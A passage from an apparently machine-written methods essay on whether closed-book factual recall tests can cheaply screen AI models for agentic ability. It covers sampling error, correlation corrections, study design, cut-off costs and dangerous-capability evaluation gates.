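| Lasso | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| Regression corrected by the sample | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Regression is much more accurate than a simple average when the new models are similar to the ones it was fitted on. When the new models are stronger, its error is three times as large as the simple average's. Adding questions barely helps regression on stronger models. With 200 questions, its error was still 11.1 points, while the simple average's fell to 2.0. The regression is fitted to the relationship between sample scores and full scores among weak models, and that relationship doesn't hold for stronger ones.

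The method in the last row still works because it corrects for errors in its predictions. It uses other models' results to predict which questions the new model will get right, measures how far off those predictions were on the 50 questions the model answered, and adjusts its estimate for the rest by that amount. If the predictions are useless, it does about as well as the simple average.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that doubling the random sample from 50 to 100 questions beats every method, even for similar models. Their averages support this only for stronger models, where 100 random questions gave an error of 3.1 points, lower than any method gave with 50. For similar models, 100 random questions gave an error of 3.3 points, while regression on 50 questions gave 2.9.

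#### How far PACE answers this

PACE deals with one part of the problem, since the leave-one-out results show that it overfits much less than Lasso. But Zhang and colleagues found a different problem at the frontier. Their second method failed on stronger models even though it chose its questions at random, which left no selection to overfit.

PACE's own test is also closer to their easy experiment than to their hard one. Of its 14 models, 11 share a developer with at least one other: three Claude models and two each from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 series, Gemini 3, Kimi and MiniMax. When one of these 11 is left out, a model from the same developer stays in the data. Predicting Claude Opus 4.6 when Claude Opus 4.5 is in the data is much easier than predicting a model from a new developer. Song and colleagues acknowledge that errors may grow for models unlike those in the study, and recommend refreshing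 the set regularly. They don't report a test in which all the fitted models were older or weaker than the one they predicted.

PACE and a recall gate are also more vulnerable to prediction errors than the methods Zhang and colleagues tested. Those methods estimate a benchmark score from a sample of the benchmark's own questions, so they can always fall back on the sample's plain average. PACE never runs any of the agentic tasks, and a model's average on visual puzzles or SimpleQA isn't an estimate of how many software problems it can solve. Both PACE and a recall gate have to rely entirely on patterns among earlier models, and that reliance is what failed in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

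If the prediction fails for much stronger models, it may well underrate them, because a regression that shrinks its weights tends to pull its predictions towards the average of the models it was fitted on. A gate that relies on the prediction could then wrongly reject the model the evaluator most wants to find.

Some evidence suggests that the problem is milder in practice. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* predicts a model's missing scores from its scores on other benchmarks. The paper tested this method on 27 new models, using five known scores for each and otherwise only data from before that model's release. The median error was 4.8 points, barely above the 4.6 points on the paper's main data. These results may differ from Zhang and colleagues' because a new release is usually only a little better than the last one, whereas their experiment left a wide gap between the fitted models and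 the new ones. The median also hides the worst errors, and the benchmarks here were not only agentic.

In the same paper, the best cheap set of five benchmarks was GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, two sets of maths problems and a coding test, with a median error of 4.55 points. Unlike PACE's, this set includes two knowledge tests, but both are multiple-choice, so they aren't evidence for using open recall.

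### Running a few of the real tasks

Evaluators can also avoid an indirect test by running a small part of the agentic benchmark itself. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) repeatedly drew random tasks from a group of agentic benchmarks and compared the resulting model rankings with those from the full benchmarks. Fifteen tasks per benchmark gave an average rank correlation of 0.93 and cut the cost by an estimated 82%. Thirty tasks per benchmark gave 0.98. These correlations are slightly inflated because the sampled tasks also count toward the full ranking, and 15 tasks from a single benchmark would do worse than 15 from each of several. Both correlations are still well above PACE's 0.81.

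*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) recommends choosing tasks by difficulty. Across eight benchmarks and 33 harnesses, Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had completed. This removed 44–70% of the tasks, and the rankings stayed reliable even when the harness changed or newer agents were tested. Predictions of the actual scores became worse under the same changes. So even a sample of the real tasks may predict the order of new agents better than their scores, and it is safer to use for picking the best few candidates than for checking whether each reaches 50%.

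Tasks of medium difficulty are good for ranking agents, but tasks that nearly every adequate agent completes are better for screening out inadequate ones. These easier tasks do little to distinguish between two good agents, but a model that fails several of them is very probably not an adequate agent.

A sample too small to rank models can still screen out very weak ones. Suppose an evaluator runs 15 random tasks and rejects any model that completes three or fewer. A model that would complete 60% of the full benchmark has about a 0.2% chance of rejection, compared with 94% for a model that would complete only 10%. These figures follow from the binomial distribution and require no assumption about how recall relates to agentic skill.

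At the prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Song and colleagues' paper, the full SWE-bench Verified benchmark costs $595, 15 of its tasks cost about $18, and a recall test of a hundred short questions costs around a dollar. Switching from the full benchmark to the 15 tasks therefore saves about $577 per model, and switching from those tasks to the recall test saves only about $17 more. The recall test also avoids the work of setting up a harness, but an evaluator who plans to run the full benchmark on the models that pass needs the harness anyway.

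The case for a test without tools is stronger when nobody can run the model as an agent yet, or when a developer wants to check hundreds of versions during training. But a fixed set of questions has another drawback, which Song and colleagues point out about their own. Once developers know which questions decide the result, they can train a model to answer them without making it a better agent. A recall test is especially easy to game this way because a model can memorize its short answers.

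## How to measure the correlation properly

A recall test is useful as a screen only if its scores track agentic scores across models. Correlating two columns of a leaderboard can greatly overstate or understate this relationship. Random error and a narrow choice of models usually lower the correlation, while shared causes and overlapping tests raise it. In the calculations below, numbers without a cited source are illustrative.

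### Error in each score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample of all the questions the evaluator could have asked. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, then

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 questions and 1.6 with 1,000.

This formula works badly for small tests and extreme scores. It relies on the central limit theorem, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against error bars based on that theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model gets none of 50 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although the model's true accuracy could be as high as 7%. A gate based on obscure facts has its cut-off in this range of scores near zero.

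Related questions also carry less information than the formula assumes. A model that has learned a list of Colombian municipalities, for example, will get many of SimpleQA's questions about them right together. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction:

effective number of questions = n / (1 + (m − 1)c),

where m is the average size of a group of related questions and c is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 questions are worth about 526 independent ones. The loss can be much larger when researchers reuse prompts. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), which put the same 350 prompts to eight versions of Gemini, estimates that its 8,830 responses carry as much information as 1,716 independent ones.

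Giving every model the same questions makes comparisons more precise, because an unusually hard sample lowers all the scores together. Suppose two models each have a standard error of 5 points. If they answer different questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 7.1 points. If they answer the same questions and their results correlate at 0.5, that standard error falls to 5.0 points by Miller's formula for paired scores.

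Even so, very small tests can't reliably separate similar models. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) compared small subsets of benchmarks with the full versions and found that ranking similar models consistently often took about 250 questions. With 25 questions from MMLU-Pro, about half of the comparisons between 8-billion-parameter models were unreliable.

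Agentic scores vary between runs as well. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. A model's score on a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the pass. A difference of two or three points between agents may therefore be noise.

Repeating each task helps, but adding tasks usually helps more. If an evaluator runs n tasks K times each, Miller's analysis gives

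variance of the score = (variance between tasks + variance between runs / K) / n.

If the tasks' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, running 100 tasks three times each gives a standard error of 3.7 points. Running 300 tasks once each takes the same number of runs but lowers the standard error to 2.9 points. The evaluator still needs to repeat some tasks to measure how noisy the scores are.

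### How noise lowers the correlation

The reliability of a test is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between models. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the error has one of 5 points, the reliability is 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8. Unreliable scores weaken a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(recall reliability × agentic reliability).

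With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, a true correlation of 0.80 appears as 0.68. Dividing 0.68 by the same square root recovers the 0.80.

This correction can fail badly if the reliability estimates are poor. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, tried it on two measures of how hard images are for a model to learn, with reliabilities estimated from only two training runs. In 70 of 100 image classes, the corrected correlation had an absolute value above 1, which is impossible. They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then using the upper end of each reliability's confidence interval, which keeps the correction modest. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) adds that the correction is only approximate for rank correlations.

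The reliability estimate must also reflect differences between models. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting an intraclass correlation for benchmarks such as GAIA. This statistic compares the variation between tasks with the variation between repeated runs, so a benchmark could score high on it and still not distinguish two similar models.

An evaluator deciding whether to use a gate should correct only for error in the agentic scores, because the gate will always use noisy recall scores. In the example, that gives 0.68/√0.9, or 0.72. The full correction gives 0.80, which describes how closely the underlying abilities are related, but no real test could match that figure.

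### Few models, and related ones

The standard way to find a confidence interval for a correlation r is to convert it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. The interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of z, and the last step converts its ends back into correlations. An observed correlation of 0.80 from 14 models, the size of PACE's sample, has a 95% interval of about 0.47 to 0.93. For a rank correlation, a common adjustment widens this to about 0.40 to 0.94. Fifty models would narrow the unadjusted interval to 0.67 to 0.88.

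When a study has few models, one model can determine the correlation. In *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026), the correlation between size and score across 11 models was 0.41, but it became −0.31 without one small, old model. The paper uses rank correlations to reduce this problem, but they can also change a lot when one model is removed. Leaving Gemini 3.1 Pro out of DeepSeek's table moved one rank correlation from 0.11 to 0.77. A study should therefore report how much the correlation changes when each model is left out in turn.

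The interval formula also assumes that models are independent observations, but they often share training data, designs or even weights. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to make the same mistakes if they had the same developer, the same architecture or similar sizes. Two Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Related models' outputs are similar enough that *PhyloLM* (2024) could reconstruct known model families from outputs alone.

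The formula for related questions gives a rough estimate of how much precision is lost when models are related. If 60 models come in families of three, and results within a family correlate at 0.5, the sample provides about as much information as 30 independent models. The confidence interval around a correlation of 0.80 then widens from 0.69–0.88 to 0.62–0.90.

Leaderboards make this worse by listing the same model several times. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied 421 configurations (one model at one reasoning setting) from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. Adjusting for release date reduced the largest factor's share of the variance by 14.9 percentage points when each configuration had its own row, and by 24.1 points when each model had only one row.

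*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) instead kept 114 models, chosen so that no two models' patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. This can detect related models even when developers haven't disclosed the relationship.

Including several models from the same family can change the correlation as well as its confidence interval. Within a family, the largest model usually recalls the most and is often the best agent. A sample of a few families in several sizes could therefore show a high correlation even if recall didn't predict agentic ability among similar-sized models from different developers. Calculating the correlation separately within and between families would show whether this has happened.

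### A narrow range of models

Recall separates a tiny model from a leading one more easily than it separates two leading models. Let u be the standard deviation of recall scores in a narrower group divided by the standard deviation across all models. Then

correlation in the narrower group = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

If the correlation is 0.80 across all models and the spread of recall scores in the narrower group is 40% of the original, the correlation within that group falls to 0.47. This calculation assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter throughout. That assumption would fail if agentic tasks required a minimum level of recall, because agentic scores would rise steeply up to that level and flatten above it.

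A narrow range also lowers reliability. In the earlier example, the true scores had a standard deviation of 10 points and the error had a standard deviation of 5. If the true spread shrinks to 4 points but the error stays the same, the reliability of the recall test falls from 0.8 to 0.39. If the same happens to the agentic scores, a true correlation of 0.80 across all models appears as about 0.26 in the narrower group.

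The right range of models for measuring the correlation is the range the evaluator will screen. Someone choosing between this month's leading models needs the correlation among those models, while someone screening every open model needs the correlation across all of them.

The choice of agentic benchmark can also narrow the range of models. In Zhu's data, 418 configurations had a score on AA-Omniscience, but three newer benchmarks of professional and agentic work each had scores for only 112 to 121. Zhu describes the 96 configurations with complete scores as frontier configurations, so a correlation among them is weak evidence about models with very low recall. The agentic benchmarks Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-bench (the predecessor of τ³-bench) are better suited to testing the floor claim because each covers 413 configurations, including many weaker ones.

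### Shared causes

Recall and agentic scores may rise together because both depend on general capability. A partial correlation estimates what remains between two scores, x and y, among models with the same value of a third, g:

partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xg r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²)).

Suppose recall and agentic scores correlate at 0.75, and each correlates at 0.85 with general capability. The partial correlation between recall and agentic scores, controlling for capability, is (0.75 − 0.7225)/0.2775, or 0.10. If an evaluator already had the capability score, adding the recall test would raise the explained share of variance in agentic scores only from 72.3% to 72.5%.

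A noisy capability score would make recall look more useful than it is. Suppose general capability fully explains the link between recall and agentic scores, so the true partial correlation is zero. If the capability score has a reliability of 0.8, the formula gives a partial correlation of 0.34, because recall helps measure the part of capability that the score misses. Recall might still help an evaluator predict agentic scores, but this correlation wouldn't show that agents need the facts.

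A partial correlation near zero wouldn't refute the causal claim either. If stored knowledge helps make a model capable, controlling for capability removes part of the effect the claim describes.

Kearns controlled for model size, but most developers of leading closed models don't publish it. Zhu instead controlled for release date, which accounted for about half of the variance in the largest factor. As Zhu points out, newer models are better, so adjusting for date removes real progress along with any coincidental trend.

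Zhu's data also come closest to the missing published comparison of open recall with agentic work. They include AA-Omniscience, a recall test, among 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu then adjusted for date and fitted three factors, and AA-Omniscience grouped with agentic work rather than with difficult science questions. It had a loading of 0.69 on the factor that also included GDPval (0.84) and Terminal-Bench Hard (0.82), while GPQA Diamond's loading on that factor was 0.01.

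This is weak evidence for the ranking claim. The rule Zhu set in advance supported one factor, not three. AA-Omniscience's main score also penalizes wrong answers, so differences in how often models abstain could explain some of the correlation.

### Tests that overlap

Correlating a recall test with an index that contains it is circular. If an index is the average of ten uncorrelated tests with equal spread, each test still correlates with the index at 1/√10, or 0.32. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between its capabilities index and the benchmarks it compared, and says this is expected because the index uses all of those benchmarks.

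Controlling for such an index causes the opposite error. If the ten tests are unrelated, controlling for their average gives any two of them a partial correlation of −0.11. Krakauer's negative correlations between benchmarks came from the same effect.

An evaluator can avoid both errors by building the index without the recall test, the agentic test, or any benchmark closely related to either. An index that drops SimpleQA but keeps SimpleQA Verified would still contain many of the same questions. To address this overlap, Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, hold out whole families of benchmarks that share questions or derive from one another. Zhu held out one benchmark at a time, so the tests used to predict Terminal-Bench v2.1 still included Terminal-Bench Hard.

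A shared grader can also create a correlation. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that two benchmarks both being scored by a language model was a stronger predictor of similar results than both measuring the same concept. If one model grades both the recall answers and the agents' reports, its biases could raise or lower both scores. A study should use agentic tests that a program can check, such as whether a database ends up in the right state.

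### The harness and the settings

An agentic score measures a model together with its harness. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. They found that earlier work had tested at least four of these models in the same harness on only two of the benchmarks. Correlations based on published agentic scores will therefore often mix differences between models with differences between harnesses.

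Those differences can be large. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a harness designed for software problems beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons. If richer developers can afford both larger models and better harnesses, recall will correlate with agentic scores partly for reasons unrelated to the models' abilities.

Using the same harness for every model can still favor some models. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web agents, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in the BrowserUse harness, while OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. The choice of harness could therefore change the ranking. A study should run every model in each of at least two harnesses and report the correlation for each harness.

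Technical faults add more noise. On three of the benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Kapoor and colleagues also found that some providers changed a model's weights without notice, and that services that route requests to several providers could supply differently compressed versions of a model under one name. The recall and agentic tests should therefore use the same provider and run at about the same time.

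The recall and agentic tests should also use the same reasoning setting, because a study that measures recall without reasoning and agentic work with it is in effect comparing two different models. More reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of Kapoor and colleagues' 36 comparisons, and Li found that thinking could lower or raise recall.

Averaging scores over settings can hide changes in which model does better. On a set of science questions, Li and Ni found that Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but trailed it by 16.6 points when the prompt contained two. The average puts Qwen 6.4 points ahead. Li and Ni recommend analysing each named setting separately, which for a recall study means calculating separate correlations with and without reasoning.

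### Leaked questions and accidental search

Leaked questions raise recall scores, just as stored answers raise search scores. A model that can recall 30% of the facts scores 44% if it has also memorized the answers to a random 20% of the questions. When a developer's training data contains both the recall test and the agentic test, both scores rise, and the correlation between them may rise too.

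Leaks can also come from the harness or the web. Kapoor and colleagues found that a harness in τ-bench's official code included real benchmark tasks among its examples, so they discarded its results. On AssistantBench, which tests web research, they identified eight cases where an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. They discovered these problems by using language models to search the agents' logs, and a correlation study would need to do the same.

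Leaving search on during a closed-book test can do more damage. Suppose 14 models would rank identically on recall and agentic work, but the one with the weakest recall uses a search engine during the recall test and comes first. That one mistake lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.60.

The evaluator can look for search calls in the logs, but some services may not show them. The evaluator can also ask a few questions about very recent events. Models without tools scored below 2% on *LiveBrowseComp*'s questions about recent facts, so a model that answers many such questions correctly probably has access to search.

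### A study design

Researchers could avoid most of these errors by choosing the models and tests themselves instead of using whatever scores developers have published. The table gives one possible design.

| Part of the study | Choice |
|---|---|
| Models | 60 models from at least 20 families, all released within a year, with one reasoning setting each |
| Recall tests | 1,000 new, private questions about obscure facts, and 250 easy ones |
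| Rival cheap tests | Instruction-following, planning and single function calls, at about the same cost |
| Agentic tests | 100 tasks each in web research, customer service and command-line work |
| Harnesses | The same two for every model |
| Controls | Release date, size, price at launch, and a capability score that excludes all these tests and their relatives |
| Later check | 20 models released after the first analysis |

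The sample needs both weak and strong models to test the floor claim. It also needs models that recall little but were trained heavily for tool use, such as gpt-oss-20b and REDSearcher, because these are the most likely counterexamples. New questions are less likely to have leaked into training data. The agentic tests differ in how much stored knowledge they should require. If recall helps agents by guiding their searches, it should predict success at web research better than success at tasks set in a fictional shop.

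A model's price can stand in for its size when developers don't publish parameter counts, but it has to be the price at launch. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after release, although the model would have stored the same facts.

The main agentic tests would take 36,000 runs. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1.84 per run, so these would cost about $66,000. Repeating some runs to measure reliability would add to that cost.

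#### Predictions registered in advance

Researchers who compare several recall scores, agentic tests and harnesses could find a strong correlation in one combination by chance. They should therefore publicly register their predictions and methods before collecting any scores. The registered plan should name the main recall score, the smallest correlation that would support the ranking claim, and the cut-off for testing the floor claim.

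Zhu, for example, set four hypotheses and their thresholds 59 minutes before capturing the leaderboard data. One hypothesis required a drop of at least 15 percentage points, and Zhu reported the actual drop of 14.9 as a failure. However, Zhu deposited the plan only afterwards, so the evidence for its timing is file records rather than a registry's timestamp.

Zhu's plan also didn't specify which regression method to use, and the choice changed the result. Zhu predicted a held-out benchmark either from the average of the other benchmarks or from three factors. The three factors predicted better than the average with linear regression but worse with methods based on decision trees. A recall study should name one method in advance and report the others as checks.

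#### Does recall add anything?

The last step is to test whether recall improves predictions for models that played no part in the analysis.

1. Leave out one whole family of models.
2. Using the remaining families, predict agentic scores from release date, size and price.
3. Make a second set of predictions that also uses the capability score.
4. Add recall to each set.
5. Compare all four sets of predictions with the actual scores of the family left out.
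6. Repeat for every family, then fix the methods and test them on the 20 later models.

The gain from recall is

gain = mean squared error without recall − mean squared error with recall.

The team would compute a confidence interval by resampling whole model families, because resampling individual models would treat closely related models as independent. The later models are the hardest test, because Zhang and colleagues found that prediction methods often failed on models stronger than those they were fitted on.

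Recall may have little room to improve on a good capability score. In Zhu's data, the average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in held-out scores for professional and agentic work, and using three factors instead raised this to 81%. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) shows that if general capability correlates at 0.87 with a target, even a test that tracked the target perfectly would correlate at only 0.49 with the part that capability leaves unexplained. The reduction in prediction error is therefore easier to interpret than a correlation with that unexplained part.

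Which comparison matters depends on what the evaluator already knows about the model. A new model usually comes with a price and sometimes a parameter count, but it may have no independent capability score for weeks. If a recall test improves on predictions from size and price but not on predictions from the capability score, it is useful mainly until that score is available. The evaluator should put the rival tests through the same steps and switch to one of them if it reduces the error more at the same cost.

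Zhu's released data include 409 configurations with scores on AA-Omniscience, τ²-bench and Terminal-Bench Hard. Without running new tests, researchers could group these configurations by model family and adjust for release date to get a rough first estimate of how much the AA-Omniscience score helps predict the other two.

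## Choosing a cut-off and testing it

A correlation describes all the models in a study, but the harmful screening errors, rejections of good agents, occur only below the cut-off. Two recall tests with the same correlation can reject very different numbers of good agents. An evaluator therefore has to count those rejections and decide how much harm each one does.

### One hundred models

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator has 100 models, 40 of which are capable, meaning they would pass the agentic test. The evaluator gives all 100 a recall test and rejects those that score below the cut-off.

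| | Admitted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Not capable | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of capable models that the gate admits, here 36/40, or 90%. Specificity is the share of the other models that it rejects, 36/60, or 60%. Of the 40 rejected models, 4 were capable, or 10%.

The share of rejections that are wrong is easy to confuse with the share of capable models that are rejected. Both are 10% here only because the number of rejected models happens to equal the number of capable ones. If 80 of the 100 models were capable, a gate with the same sensitivity and specificity would reject 8 capable models and 12 others, so 40% of its rejections would be wrong. If only 10 were capable, it would reject 1 capable model and 54 others, so fewer than 2% would be wrong. A gate is therefore much more useful for sorting through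 hundreds of small open models than for choosing among the current leading ones, most of which are capable.

If recall and agentic scores both follow a bell curve, the gate in the table needs a correlation of about 0.75 between them. The correlation is 0.50 for the 14 recent models from DeepSeek's and Reflection AI's tables. At that level, if a gate rejected 40 models, about eight of them would be capable, compared with 16 if the 40 were rejected at random.

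A modest correlation between recall and agentic skill can be enough for screening if the worst agents also have the lowest recall scores. Suppose the 20 models with the lowest recall are also the 20 worst agents, and recall is otherwise unrelated to agentic skill. The rank correlation is only about 0.48, but a cut-off that rejects those 20 models makes no false rejections.

### What the gate saves

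At the Claude Sonnet 4.5 prices in Song and colleagues' cost table, SWE-bench Verified costs $595, or $1.19 a task, and a recall test of 100 questions should cost at most about $1. The gate saves $23,800 by avoiding 40 full evaluations, and the recall tests cost $100. That leaves a net saving of $23,700, or $5,925 for each of the four capable models the gate screens out. If missing a capable model costs the evaluator more than about $5,900, the gate loses money.

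Because the recall test is so cheap, a simpler formula gives nearly the same answer:

break-even loss ≈ cost of a full evaluation / share of rejected models that were capable.

Here the break-even loss is $595/0.10, or $5,950. Making the recall test free would raise it by only $25, while halving the share of wrong rejections would double it. So there is little reason to save money on the questions.

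Newer models can cost more to test. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists prices from June 2026 for a full pass of SWE-bench Verified, including $760 for GPT-5.5 and $935 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At $935, the break-even loss rises to about $9,300. GAIA cost $122 with GPT-5.5, which would lower the break-even loss to about $1,200. Ndzomga puts the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800. None of these figures includes the staff time needed to set up a harness.

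Evaluators can also save money by stopping runs early. Shi and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict from an agent's steps so far whether it would complete a task, and stopped the run once a classifier's confidence was high enough. On SWE-bench Verified, this cut input tokens by 33% and output tokens by 29%, and changed each agent's score by 1.1 percentage points on average. If costs fall by about 30%, an evaluator who runs all 100 models this way saves about $17,900, three-quarters of what the gate saves, and still tests every model. However, the method needs records of earlier agents' runs on the same benchmark.

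### Moving the cut-off

A lower cut-off rejects fewer capable models but also saves less testing. The next table shows this trade-off, assuming that recall scores follow a bell curve with the same spread among the capable models as among the others. The third row is the original gate.

| Capable models rejected | Other models rejected | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of rejections that are wrong | Net saving | Break-even loss |
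|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 97.5% | 33% | 5% | $12,400 | $12,400 |
| 2 | 27 | 95% | 45% | 7% | $17,200 | $8,600 |
| 4 | 36 | 90% | 60% | 10% | $23,700 | $5,900 |
| 8 | 45 | 80% | 75% | 15% | $31,400 | $3,900 |

The break-even loss shows only whether a gate is better than no gate, so the evaluator has to compare neighbouring rows to find the best cut-off. Moving from the third row to the fourth rejects 13 more models and saves another $7,700, but four of the 13 are capable. The stricter cut-off is therefore better only if missing a capable model costs less than about $1,900.

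Suppose it costs $5,000. The original gate still saves $3,700 compared with having no gate, so an evaluator who made only that comparison would keep it. The gate in the first row saves $7,400, and the one in the last row loses $8,600.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), which concerns tests for dangerous capabilities, advises evaluators to agree on thresholds while designing the test rather than debate them during the evaluation. This advice also suits a recall screen, since an evaluator who sees the scores first may be tempted to move the cut-off for a favoured model. The evaluator should also check the cut-off on models that were not used to choose it.

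Models may score just below the cut-off because of sampling error, so it is sensible to give them the full test anyway. A more careful rule would use prediction intervals, such as the 90% intervals that *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* attaches to the benchmark scores it predicts. An evaluator could reject a model only if its whole interval falls below the pass mark. A model unlike earlier ones should get a wide interval and therefore a full test.

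### How much evidence a gate needs

To conclude with 95% confidence that a gate rejects fewer than 5% of capable models, an evaluator needs to test it on at least 59 unrelated capable models and find that it admits them all. A gate that rejects 5% of capable models has a 0.95^n chance of admitting all n, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. If the gate rejects one of the capable models, the evaluator needs a total of 93, and if it rejects two, 124.

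The gate in the example admitted 36 of 40 capable models. If that had been a real trial, the gate's true rate of rejecting them could be as high as 21%.

If 40% of candidates are capable, finding 59 capable models takes about 148 candidates. Giving all of them both tests would cost about $88,000, almost four times what the gate saves on 100 models. The trial is worth running only if the evaluator will screen many more models or if several evaluators share the cost. Related models raise the cost because the trial needs more of them. If the models come in families of three and results within a family correlate at 0.5, it needs about 118 capable models.

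Most published samples are much smaller. The last column below shows how high the false rejection rate could be, with 95% confidence, even if a gate had admitted every model or agent in the sample.

| Sample | Models or agents | Possible false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recent models that reached 60% on Terminal-Bench | 12 | 22% |
| Song and colleagues | 14 | 19% |
| Shi and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 17% |
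| Shi and colleagues, Toolathlon | 22 | 13% |
| *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, new releases | 27 | 11% |
| Shi and colleagues, TerminalBench | 37 | 8% |
| *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, all models | 84 | 4% |

Only the first row tests a recall cut-off, and that cut-off, 36%, was chosen using the same data it was tested on. The other rows give best-case figures because they assume that every model or agent is capable. The table of scores for the sample of 84 is only 23.3% full, so far fewer of those models may have both a recall score and a given agentic score.

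Zhu's leaderboard data, which cover 409 configurations, are the best place to start. They may well include 59 capable models, even counting each model only once.

### Choosing, training and repairing models

Someone choosing a model to deploy needs only one good one. The gate rejects four of the 40 capable models, so it has a 10% chance of rejecting the best one if that model is as likely to be rejected as the others. Using the gate then saves money on average if the best model's advantage over the runner-up is worth less than about $237,000. For a company that spends $2 million a year on agents, the advantage would exceed that amount if the best model cut the bill by 12%.

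This calculation probably understates the risk of a recall gate. The gate tends to reject small models, which are often cheap to run, and a small model trained heavily for tool use could be the bargain the company is looking for.

During training, a developer compares successive versions of the same model, called checkpoints. A false rejection does little harm here because another checkpoint will soon follow. The developer can also run a $1 test almost 600 times for the price of one pass through SWE-bench Verified. Song and colleagues suggest using their selected questions this way.

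Closed-book recall is a poor choice for this job, though. If the current training stage teaches tool use, the model's recall may hardly change while it becomes a much better agent. A recall test would be more useful for detecting a sudden drop in recall, which could mean that training had damaged the model.

Recall questions are best suited to catching a broken installation. Suppose a working model answers 99% of a set of very easy questions correctly, and the evaluator investigates any model that gets three or more out of 20 wrong. The chance of a false alarm is about 0.1%, and the chance of missing a faulty installation that gets half the answers wrong is about 0.02%. A false alarm wastes only a few minutes, because the evaluator checks the software and reruns the test instead of discarding the model. The check should include a tool call or two, since an installation can answer questions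 properly and still garble its calls.

### Deciding whether to test for dangerous capabilities

Developers also use small tests to decide whether a model needs a full evaluation for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In this use, a false rejection means that developers don't fully evaluate a dangerous model.

The calculation changes when the possible harm is catastrophic. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even if an unexamined model had a one-in-a-million chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected loss would be $100,000, or 17 times the break-even loss in the example, before counting any deaths.

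*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, quotes several existing gates of this kind. The AI company Magic said it would adopt a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations if its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. G42, another developer, would presume a model safe if it scored lower on relevant open benchmarks than an outside model already found to be clearly below the danger threshold. Anthropic's policy at the time required no further testing for a model that wasn't "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed.

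METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy template for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones. Its example list of easy-to-run benchmarks includes SimpleQA, a factual-recall test, alongside tests of general knowledge, maths and programming, and leaves the cut-offs blank for the developer to fill in. A model avoids the full evaluation only if it scores below every cut-off on this list and on a second list of tests closer to the dangerous capabilities.

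Under that rule, a low SimpleQA score can't exempt a model that does well at maths or programming. Adding SimpleQA to the list can only increase the number of models that get a full evaluation. The rule is much safer than using recall alone, since a model like gpt-oss-20b can recall very little and still be a competent agent.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar sequence. Developers can first compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of models already judged safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, they test for particular skills that an attacker would need, and then simulate parts of an attack. For the first step, the paper recommends benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader capabilities, giving mathematical reasoning, scientific understanding and general problem-solving as examples.

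A cut-off for dangerous capabilities also needs a safety margin. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, developers can't run these evaluations constantly, so they set the warning threshold below the dangerous level. They measure the margin in months or in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Recall would be a poor measure of it. Li found that recall stayed almost flat among models of the same size while reasoning scores rose, so a small model could approach the dangerous level without getting much closer to a recall cut-off.

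### A second test for rejected models

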